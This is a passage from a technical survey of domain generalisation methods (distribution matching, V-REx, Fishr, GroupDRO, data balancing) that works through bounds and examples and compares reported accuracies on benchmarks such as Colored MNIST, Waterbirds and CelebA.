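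Neither penalty uses the labels, so neither can detect a change in how a feature relates to the label. In Colored MNIST, about half the images in each environment are red, so the distribution of colour is nearly the same across environments, and matching distributions does not discourage a model from using colour.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that the error in a second environment is at most the sum of three terms: the error in the first environment, the distance between the feature distributions, and the average difference between the two environments' correct labels for the same features. DANN reduces the first two terms, on the assumption that the third is small.

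Matching can even make the third term large. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the only input lies between −1 and 0 in the first environment, where the label is 1 above −0.5. In the second environment, it lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. The rule "the label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is always right in both environments. A representation that adds 1 to inputs from the first environment and subtracts 1 from those in the second matches the two distributions perfectly, but a value above 0.5 then means label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second. Any classifier that uses this representation has error rates in the two environments that add up to 100%. With labels from both environments, a developer would see these errors in the training loss. In domain adaptation, the second environment has no labels, so the training loss doesn't reveal the problem.

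### Different prevalences force errors

If 20% of patients at hospital A have a disease and 60% at hospital B do, the outputs of a perfect diagnosis must have different distributions at the two hospitals. Any features from which a classifier could compute that diagnosis must also differ in distribution.

If the features do match, every classifier built on them gives a positive result to the same share of patients, $q$, at both hospitals. Its error rate is at least $|q - 0.2|$ at A and at least $|q - 0.6|$ at B, so

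$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \ge 0.4.$$

A model that is right about every patient at A is therefore wrong about at least 40% of patients at B.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching. Let $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, and $Z$ the features. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

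$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A, Y_B) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A, Z_B)\big)^2.$$

The proof uses two inequalities. The distance between the two hospitals' predictions is at most the distance between their features, and the distance between true and predicted labels at each hospital is at most the square root of its error rate. The distance between the hospitals' true labels is therefore at most the feature distance plus the two square roots, and rearranging gives the bound.

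When the prevalences are 20% and 60% and the features match perfectly, the bound is about 0.06, far below the 0.4 found by counting. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound may not be the tightest. In the example with reversed labels, the bound is zero, even though the error rates add up to 1.

CORAL's covariance penalty does not always increase with the difference in prevalence between hospitals. The outputs of a perfect diagnosis have a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ at A and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ at B, so CORAL penalises them. If the prevalence at B were 80%, both variances would be 0.16 and the penalty would be zero, even though the hospitals' prevalences would differ more.

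Zhao and colleagues also used DANN to transfer digit classifiers between three image collections with different label proportions. In all four tasks, accuracy on the target collection rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy on the source collection kept rising. This fits the bound, but other differences between the collections could also contribute to the decline.

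### Matching features within each class

Class-conditional matching requires $P(g(X) \mid Y = y)$ to be the same in every environment for each label $y$. A perfect diagnosis meets this condition even when disease prevalence differs between two hospitals, because it is positive for all sick patients and negative for all healthy ones at both. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call the condition generalised label shift because it applies the label-shift assumption to learned features rather than raw inputs.

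They prove that if the condition holds, the error rates in the two environments of any classifier built on the features add up to at most twice its highest error rate on any class in the first environment. In the hospital example, the model misclassifies 20% of each class at A, so the limit is 40%, which is also the actual sum.

When every environment has labels, a developer can compare the features class by class. In domain adaptation the target has no labels, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the source instead. To match B's proportions of sick and healthy patients, each sick patient at A needs a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and each healthy one a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The shadow's weighted frequency at A is then 56%, the same as at B, so training against a DANN-style discriminator no longer favours removing it.

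The weights can be estimated without labels from B. At A, 16% of all patients are sick with a positive prediction and 16% are healthy with a positive prediction. Another 4% are sick and 64% healthy with negative ones. At B, 56% of predictions are positive and 44% negative. This gives two equations,

$$0.16\,w_{\text{sick}} + 0.16\,w_{\text{healthy}} = 0.56, \qquad 0.04\,w_{\text{sick}} + 0.64\,w_{\text{healthy}} = 0.44,$$

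whose solution is 3 and 0.5. The calculation is valid only if the features already satisfy the class-conditional requirement, so in practice the team updates the weights and the features in alternation.

To test the effect of label proportions, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source images for half of the digits. DANN then averaged 83.2% on the target digits. Reweighting only the classification loss with the true proportions raised this to 84.5%, while reweighting only the matching term raised it to 94.4%. Nearly all the lost accuracy therefore came from matching distributions with different label proportions. These are the highest accuracies each method reached on the test data during training, so they all overstate performance and don't show DANN's later decline.

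Class-conditional matching suits problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces a shadow. It can select the wrong feature when a feature causes the label, as exposure causes damage in the dust example. Among workers with the same damage, the variance of exposure is 5 in one training environment and 10 in the other, so the method would discard exposure. It would keep the device's reading, because the reading is always the damage plus noise of variance 1.

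### Matching losses or their gradients

Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2021, penalises the variance of the environments' losses:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

V-REx relies on the assumption that a rule based on stable features performs equally well in every environment. This is true of Colored MNIST, where shape gives the wrong label for 25% of images in both training environments, while colour gives the wrong label for 20% in one and 10% in the other. With error rates as the losses, the objective (the sum of the losses plus $\beta$ times their variance) is 0.5 for shape and $0.3 + 0.0025\beta$ for colour, so V-REx selects shape if $\beta$ is above 80.

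The assumption fails when the labels are noisier in one environment. One hospital might confirm every diagnosis with a biopsy while another copies diagnoses from billing records. A model that recognises the disease perfectly would then appear to make more errors at the second hospital, and V-REx would penalise it for the difference.

In the dust example, noisier outcomes lead V-REx to the wrong feature. Predicting from exposure gives losses of 10 and 20 in the two training environments, so its V-REx objective is $30 + 25\beta$. Copying the device's reading gives a loss of 1 in both environments, so its objective is 2, which is lower whatever the value of $\beta$. Copying the device is also the only linear rule with equal losses in the two environments, so a stronger penalty pushes the model towards it.

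*Fishr* compares gradients instead. For each weight of the final classifier, it measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary within an environment. With $v_e$ as the list of these variances and $\bar v$ as its average over the environments, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \|v_e - \bar v\|^2.$$

Fishr compares the gradient variance of every classifier weight across environments, whereas V-REx compares only one loss per environment. In the two-input version of Colored MNIST, the labels and cues are $+1$ or $-1$. If a model multiplies one cue by a weight and the loss is half the squared error, the variance of the gradient is $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of examples in which the cue contradicts the label. The variance for shape is 0.75 in both environments, but for colour it is 0.64 in one and 0.36 in the other, so Fishr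 penalises only colour.

Fishr also goes wrong when label noise differs between environments. If shape contradicted the label in 25% of one environment's examples and 10% of the other's, the gradient variances for shape would be 0.75 and 0.36. Both methods also share IRMv1's weakness with memorisation, because their penalties are zero when a model fits the training data perfectly.

### Matching the wrong attribute

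A network can sometimes match distributions most easily by aligning images with similar backgrounds. In Waterbirds, for example, unlabelled target pictures of waterbirds on land most resemble the labelled pictures of landbirds, so matching may lead the network to classify them as landbirds.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation methods in this situation in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They divided each of three datasets into four groups by label and misleading attribute, combined three of the groups into a labelled source, and used the smallest group as the target. Every experiment had a single source, despite the paper's title. One of the datasets, CelebA, is a collection of celebrity portraits in which gender is the misleading attribute.

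| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |

DANN lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on both photograph datasets, while CORAL had mixed effects. Kim and colleagues attribute such failures to aligning backgrounds, gender or colour instead of the relevant features. They base this explanation on earlier theoretical work, including Zhao and colleagues' paper, and their own accuracy figures do not test it directly.

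The label proportions could also explain the result. Each target group contains only one class, which is the most extreme case of the counting argument. If a quarter of the source pictures showed waterbirds, a model with perfectly matched features and no source errors would recognise only a quarter of the waterbirds in the target. Both mechanisms may have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate them.

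DANN did better when the team transferred digit classifiers to targets in which every digit was equally common. With 100 unlabelled images of each digit, it raised accuracy from 63.4% to 82.0% on transfer from MNIST to USPS, a collection of digits from envelopes. With only ten images per digit, it lowered accuracy on the reverse task from 60.4% to 51.1%.

Kim and colleagues propose a method that trains on soft labels from ten classifiers, each fitted to a random sample of the source data, instead of matching feature distributions. It gives more weight to the classifiers that the current model fits worst. Without labelled target data for tuning, it reached 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA, but only 4.9% on Colored MNIST.

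### Features that help in only some environments

A method that matches the right quantity may still discard useful information if it requires the match in every environment. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) make this objection to class-conditional matching in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*. They prove that, if the overall mix of labels stays the same, adding an environment cannot increase the information about the label in the best representation that meets the requirement exactly. This is because each new environment adds constraints and removes none.

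Their example has four environments and two features. In the first two environments, $X_1$ equals the label and $X_2$ is noise. In the other two, the roles are reversed. Within each class, neither feature has the same distribution in all four environments, so neither passes the test on its own.

The example is less damaging to global invariance than it looks. If the labels and the noise both take the values $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, the sum $X_1 + X_2$ is in fact invariant, since given a label of $+1$ it is 2 half the time and 0 half the time in every environment. A classifier that uses the sum and guesses when it is 0 is right 75% of the time. Without knowing the environment, no classifier can do better, because the inputs have the same distribution in all four. Matching within subsets of environments therefore helps only if the input contains some information about which subset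 it came from.

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues try to use such signs with a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel parts, called experts, and a router that weights their outputs for each input. Their model, MESSI, has six experts. For each expert and class, it matches features between two environments more strongly when the router sends that expert more of the class's examples from both environments. Three extra terms make the routing more decisive, spread the work across experts and keep the experts different.

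They tested variants of the model on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by holding out each style in turn.

| Pairs of environments with matched features | Accuracy without the extra terms | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| All | not reported | 87.1% |
| Random selection | not reported | 87.0% |
| Chosen through the router | 88.6% | 90.9% |

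The team concludes that global matching hurts because matching all pairs scored 87.1%, while the plain model scored 89.1%. However, the model with the extra terms and no matching scored 86.9%, so the extra terms alone could account for the drop. Selective matching helped only when combined with the extra terms, and it then beat the plain model by 1.8 percentage points.

A second experiment gives better evidence that strong matching can be harmful. The team combined Colored MNIST with rotated digits and increased the number of training environments from 3 to 17, with the total number of examples fixed. In the test environment, colour was independent of the label. With the weakest CORAL penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine environments and fell to 69.4% with 17. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. MESSI peaked at 75.3%, about the most that the label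 noise allows, and fell to 73.5%. The results do not include pooled training, so we can't tell whether weak matching was better than none.

Varying the strength of class-conditional matching on one PACS split gave a similar result. Accuracy in the new style rose from 89.2% without matching to 91.7% with a small penalty, then fell to 16.1%, near chance for seven classes, with a penalty 1,000 times larger. The most accurate model was still far from invariant, since a simple classifier could identify the training environment from its features 89.5% of the time.

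### Combining stable features with the raw image

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It* that using only stable features limits accuracy, even when those features are truly stable. If the raw image contains information about the label that the stable features lack, the best predictor that uses both the image and the stable features has a lower loss in each environment than the best one that uses the stable features alone.

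However, the proof allows a different best predictor in each environment, while a developer has to fix one predictor in advance. In the dust example, the pooled rule that uses both inputs predicts better than exposure alone in training, but worse once the device is switched off. The theorem shows that unstable features can improve prediction, but it does not guarantee that a trained model will use them successfully in a new environment.

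MaskGen outlines organs, vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. A frozen network, pretrained on synthetic images, supplies features that change little between types of scanner. A second network receives these features and the original scan. Some of its input channels are randomly blanked out during training so that it cannot rely on the scan alone.

The team used six datasets, each with a different training and test condition. The table gives validation results as Dice scores, which measure overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100. The last column gives results when the program blanked out each channel half the time.

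| Region and change of condition | Stable features only | Both, no masking | Both, 50% masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumours, new type of MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MR angiography | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart, milder to severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
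| Prostate MRI, new hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

The network scored higher with both inputs and masking than with stable features alone on five of the six datasets. Without masking, adding the scan lowered the score on three of them, which fits the team's view that the network used the scan as a shortcut.

On the test data, MaskGen also beat ordinary training on the scan alone in all six cases, by 1.7 to 23.2 points. To test whether masking alone explained the improvement, Diaz and colleagues applied it inside a network that received only the scan. That network scored nearly as well as MaskGen on abdominal organs (67.0 against 67.5) but much worse on brain vessels (33.0 against 47.8).

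MaskGen gets its stable features from pretraining and uses no record of the environments. Its results therefore support combining stable and unstable features, but do not show how that approach compares with DANN, CORAL, V-REx or Fishr.

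## How many environments and examples are needed

Methods such as IRM, CORAL and V-REx compare the training environments to find what varies between them, so they depend on the number of environments. A dataset with millions of patients from three hospitals gives them only three environments to compare.

### Environments as the unit of sampling

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a finished model's average error rate over all the hospitals that might use it. The team tests it on $n$ patients at each of $m$ randomly chosen hospitals. Let $v_b$ be the variance of the true error rate between hospitals, and $v_w$ the average variance of a single patient's result (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) within a hospital. The variance of the estimate is

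$$\frac{v_b}{m} + \frac{v_w}{mn}.$$

Adding patients from the same hospitals shrinks only the second term. In the table, the error rate averages 20% across hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so $v_b = 0.01$ and $v_w = 0.15$.

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Total patients | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 points |
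| 3 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 2.0 points |

If recruiting a hospital costs as much as collecting 1,000 patient records, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to collect $\sqrt{1000\, v_w / v_b} \approx 120$ records from each hospital. Training a model usually takes far more examples than testing one, but the first term of the formula has the same effect in both cases.

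Three hospitals give even less information about how much hospitals vary. If error rates are normally distributed across hospitals, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. Invariant methods need to estimate this kind of variation for many features at once.

### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, calculate how the required number of environments depends on the set of candidate predictors and the family of possible environments. They assume that the environments are independent draws from a distribution $Q$, and look for a predictor $f$ whose error rate is at most $\tau$ in nearly all of them:

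$$P_{e \sim Q}\big[R^e(f) \le \tau\big] \ge 1 - \gamma.$$

This is close to the quantile goal of Eastwood and colleagues, except that the developer fixes the acceptable error in advance. This goal is less strict than the worst-case goal because a share $\gamma$ of environments may exceed the limit.

Dwork and colleagues assume that at least one candidate predictor's error stays below $\tau$ by some margin $\alpha$ in every environment. They make no assumption about causes or how environments are related. Their algorithm selects the candidate whose highest error across the training environments is lowest. Pooled training can fail in this setting. If one candidate has an error of 30% everywhere and another has 0% in half of the environments and 50% in the other half, pooled training picks the second, because its average is 25%.

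The domain shattering dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set of environments in which the candidate models show every possible pattern of success and failure. Success means an error below $\tau - \alpha$, and failure means an error above $\tau$. For example, with $\tau = 30\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, a model succeeds at a hospital if its error there is below 20% and fails if it is above 30%. With two hospitals and four candidate models, $D = 2$ if one model succeeds at both hospitals, one fails at both, one succeeds only at the first, and one succeeds only at the second.

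| Model | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% |

All four patterns occur, so $D = 2$. A model's success at one hospital does not determine whether it succeeds at the other. Without model 3, every model that succeeds at B also succeeds at A, and $D$ falls to 1.

With $m$ training environments, the selected predictor exceeds the error limit in at most a share

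$$O\!\left(\frac{D \log^2 m + \log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

of environments, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The symbol $O$ hides a constant factor. Apart from the logarithms, halving the share of failures takes twice as many environments. The theorem requires enough examples to measure every candidate's error accurately in each training environment, but further examples do not reduce the bound.

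No algorithm can do much better in general. Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, although it uses a somewhat stricter error limit and adds a few environments to the family. Their proof implies that if $m$ is at most half of $D$, there is a distribution of environments for which every algorithm has at least a 25% chance of failing in at least one in eight environments.

The size of $D$ depends mostly on how similar the environments are. Suppose hospitals use three types of scanner, and each candidate model has almost the same error at all hospitals that use the same type. Then $D$ is at most 3, however complex the models are. Without such similarity, the known upper bound on $D$ is proportional to the VC dimension of the candidate models times $\log(1/\alpha)$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For a large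 neural network, this bound is far higher than the number of environments any developer could collect.

### Two preprints on sample size

If more environments are available, each one might need fewer examples. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, proposes a rule of the form

$$n \ge \frac{a}{m} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the desired accuracy and the complexity of the model. With the paper's illustrative constants and a target of 0.1 for the excess loss, $a$ is about 921 and $b$ is 50. Three environments would then need 357 examples each and thirty would need 81, but even an unlimited number of environments would need 50 each. The rule leaves out a positive term from the underlying bound. Solving that bound exactly gives 711 and 144 examples.

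Zheng assumes two possible labels, a bounded loss, a finite VC dimension and labels that are seldom close to a coin flip. Each environment may have its own best classifier. In the proof, Zheng then claims that one pooled classifier has an average training loss no higher than classifiers fitted separately to each environment, when in fact its loss is no lower. If two annotators always disagree about which sentences are offensive, separate classifiers can match both perfectly, while any single classifier is wrong about half of the labels, however many sentences the annotators read. If the same classifier is best everywhere, the bound holds but is uninformative, because the pooled classifier's training loss is never higher than the best classifier's.

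In a companion preprint, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, Zheng (2026) considers training with a penalty on the size of the model's weights. The analysis assumes a bounded, convex loss that changes gradually with the prediction, and a kernel space, which is a class of smooth functions with a well-defined norm. Zheng claims that a strong penalty gives a guarantee even with little data. However, the proof rescales a standard inequality as if the training loss were a sum rather than an average. In the most favourable case, the resulting bound on sampling error shrinks 1,000-fold when the amount of data grows 100-fold, whereas the sampling error of an average would shrink only tenfold.

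Both preprints also include a term for the difference between the training and test environments, which nobody can measure without data from the test environments. In one illustration from the first preprint, this term alone adds 0.42 to the bound, for a loss that is at most 1. Neither preprint includes experiments, so the proposed sample sizes have no reliable support yet.

### When the answer is identifiable but hard to compute

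Even when the data are enough to determine the stable features, finding them may take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues construct a family of such problems in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (ICML, 2026).

Each input has many ordinary variables and one unstable variable, which equals the label times a factor that differs between environments, plus noise. A weighted sum of a few ordinary variables contains all the stable information about the label. Zhou and colleagues score each candidate sum by how well it predicts the label, and subtract a penalty if the sum's covariance with the label differs between environments. The correct sum has the highest score. Searching essentially all possible sums finds it with a moderate amount of data, even from only two environments, but the search time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

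The claim that no fast algorithm can find the sum depends on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that a certain problem of finding a few relevant variables among many is hard on average. They motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network, but they do not derive it from that problem. They also note that some similar-looking problems are easy. The result covers specially constructed cases rather than typical datasets.

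In this construction, a developer could drop the unstable variable, because it is a single input whose covariance with the label visibly differs between environments. The hard part is finding the predictive sum among the remaining variables, which would be just as hard if the data had never contained a spurious feature. The earlier result on invariant causal prediction, which assumes only that P differs from NP, is more direct evidence that searching for invariance is itself hard.

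Zhou and colleagues compared faster searches with an exhaustive search on easier synthetic data with 20 features, 4 of them stable, in 4 environments. To reach the same accuracy, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as testing all 4,845 sets of four features.

They also analyse how much data an estimator needs when computing time is unlimited. For linear models with normally distributed data, $k$ stable dimensions and $d$ dimensions in total, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

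$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how much the unstable features shift between environments, rather than a share of failures as before. Doubling $\gamma$ reduces the required sample as much as quadrupling the number of environments does, but if the environments do not differ at all, no amount of data is enough.

The formula holds only if the environments vary in every unstable direction. This requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, or 17 in the synthetic example. The fast methods could still succeed in that example with four, because they only had to choose among 20 separate features rather than find an arbitrary combination of them. They identified all of the stable features when the shift was 0.6, but only 20%, no better than guessing, when it was as small as 0.1.

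### A small-sample test on Colored MNIST

Zhou and colleagues tested whether sample size had a similar effect in a version of Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracies in the new environment, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | 500 training examples | 2,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 82.0% ± 1.2 | 93.0% ± 0.8 |
| Training that suppresses colour | 74.5% ± 1.8 | 91.5% ± 1.0 |
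| IRM | 72.0% ± 2.2 | 91.0% ± 0.9 |
| Pooled ERM | 69.0% ± 2.5 | 90.0% ± 1.2 |

This task must have less label noise than the original, in which shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. IRM beat pooled ERM by 3 points with 500 examples and by 1 point with 2,000, about one standard deviation each time. Both methods came much closer to the greyscale network as the data grew. Zhou and colleagues caution that this pattern does not prove computational hardness in neural networks. Both methods may simply have learned the digits better.

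They also tested a case in which the two training environments had the same relation between colour and label. Comparing the environments then gives no evidence against using colour to predict the label, yet IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%, against 54% for pooled ERM. With very different environments, the figures were 84% and 76%. IRM's lead was nearly the same in both cases, so much of it probably came from something other than the differences between environments.

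### What three to six environments can establish

A few environments can establish little about a population of environments. Suppose a model meets the error limit in all $m$ randomly chosen environments that played no part in its training or selection. The largest share of failing environments still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$, as shown in the table.

| Environments tested, all successful | Share of all environments that may still fail |
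|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures apply to a single finished model whose errors are measured accurately. Using the same environments to choose among many candidate models weakens the guarantee.

The guarantees for invariant methods are just as demanding. With six environments, Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold allows at most five unstable features, and Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues can require more than fifty environments for 100 inputs. These are conditions for a general guarantee, and an easy problem may need far fewer environments, as the original Colored MNIST does. A developer with data from three to six hospitals therefore has to rely on outside knowledge that hospitals differ in only a few ways.

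Some of the assumptions can be partly checked. If no candidate model does well in all the training environments, Dwork and colleagues' assumption that a universally good predictor exists is probably false, but finding a model that does well in all of them doesn't show that it will do well elsewhere. They also write that their dimension is generally difficult to compute. It is often easy to see why the assumption of random sampling fails. For example, Dwork and colleagues were motivated by the problem of transferring research from well-funded medical centres to remote communities, and a sample of well-funded centres is not a random sample of hospitals.

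Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much the training environments differ before using an invariant method. A developer trains a model on the pooled data and calculates each learned feature's correlation with the label in every environment. The developer then finds the range of each feature's correlations across environments and takes the median of those ranges. If the median is small, Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting data from more varied environments rather than more examples from similar ones.

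This check can mislead in both directions. If one feature out of ten reverses its relation to the label and the others are perfectly stable, the median range is zero. Sampling noise can also create an apparent difference: with 100 examples from each of three identical environments, a feature with no real correlation to the label would have an average range of about 0.17. In the Colored MNIST case where the environments did not differ, the measure was 0.12. The check covers only the training environments, so it cannot detect a feature that is stable in all of them but changes in a new one.

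Collecting dozens of environments is easier in some fields than others. In the cytometry problem, one laboratory's archive may contain hundreds of patients, each an environment. Dwork and colleagues leave open whether fewer training environments than their lower bound would be needed if the predictor were adjusted to unlabelled data from the new environment, such as the next patient's cells.

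## Training for the worst-performing group

If a training set contains a few photos of waterbirds on land, a developer can give them more weight to counter the misleading background. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) does this automatically by minimising the loss of the group with the largest loss instead of the average loss.

### How GroupDRO works

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into $m$ groups and look for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the largest group loss:

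$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Minimising the largest group loss also minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups, because a weighted average of group losses is never higher than the largest of them.

The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starts with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

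1. Pick a group $g$ uniformly at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the parameters by gradient descent, with the example's gradient multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose $\eta_q = 0.01$ and one of two groups has a steady loss of 1.2, the other 0.2. After 200 draws from each, the first group has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the second, or 88% of the total. Training then concentrates on the first group until its loss falls. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the parameters are averaged over $T$ steps, their worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, but neural networks have no such guarantee.

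### What counts as a group

The result depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments. If each environment is a group, predicting from colour is therefore better under GroupDRO too.

If each combination of label and colour is a group, the colour rule is wrong about every image in two of the four groups. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is 75%, compared with 0% for the colour rule.

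Sagawa and colleagues define groups by label and attribute, which requires much more information than defining them by environment. Someone must already suspect that colour is misleading and record it for every training image, whereas environment labels require only knowing where each example came from. The model does not need group labels for new images.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. Their CelebA task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in 162,770 portraits, of which 1,387 show blond men.

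They trained ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, in three ways. The first used standard settings and continued until the network fitted the training data. The second increased the penalty on large weights 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. The third stopped after one pass through the data. The table gives test accuracies, with the Waterbirds average weighted by each group's share of the training set.

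| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| GroupDRO, standard | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| GroupDRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| ERM, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| GroupDRO, early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

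Under standard settings, GroupDRO did not help on CelebA, because networks trained with and without it both classified essentially every training image correctly. When all the training losses are near zero, no group has a clearly higher loss for GroupDRO to give more weight. The networks did poorly on new images from the worst group because they had memorised training examples without learning to generalise from them. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties also lose their effect when training losses are near zero. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under these settings, although GroupDRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds.

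Strong regularisation stops the network from memorising the training data, so higher accuracy on some groups comes with lower accuracy on others. ERM then performs poorly on the rare groups. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was only 35.7% even in training, compared with 97.5% for GroupDRO.

Accuracy still drops more from training to test for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

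After a wider search over settings, GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, against 63.7% and 47.8% for ERM. The groups did not have to be exactly right. Trained on 64 CelebA groups that used lipstick-wearing in place of gender and included four irrelevant attributes, GroupDRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups.

### Balancing the data

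Balancing the training data can achieve much of this gain without a new objective. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared GroupDRO with two ways to make groups equally common. Reweighting draws examples from rare groups more often, and subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 224 images.

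The comparison included two language tasks. In MultiNLI, a model predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, a model identifies toxic online comments, and mentions of identities such as religion or race are a misleading sign of toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

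| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting by class only | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

GroupDRO has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words affect only a small part of that dataset, so full balancing discards too much data to remove a mild correlation.

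ERM also scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even ERM relied on group labels. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for ERM and from 80.5% to 65.6% for GroupDRO. ERM with group labels for validation (73.5%) therefore did better than GroupDRO with group labels for training only (65.6%).

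Subsampling depended least on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong weight penalty, it lost 1.5 points, while reweighting lost 12 and GroupDRO about 10. Linear theory suggests this is because reweighting leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, whereas discarding examples can change it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can lower the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme examples are fairly common. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' account of hard examples in the larger group.

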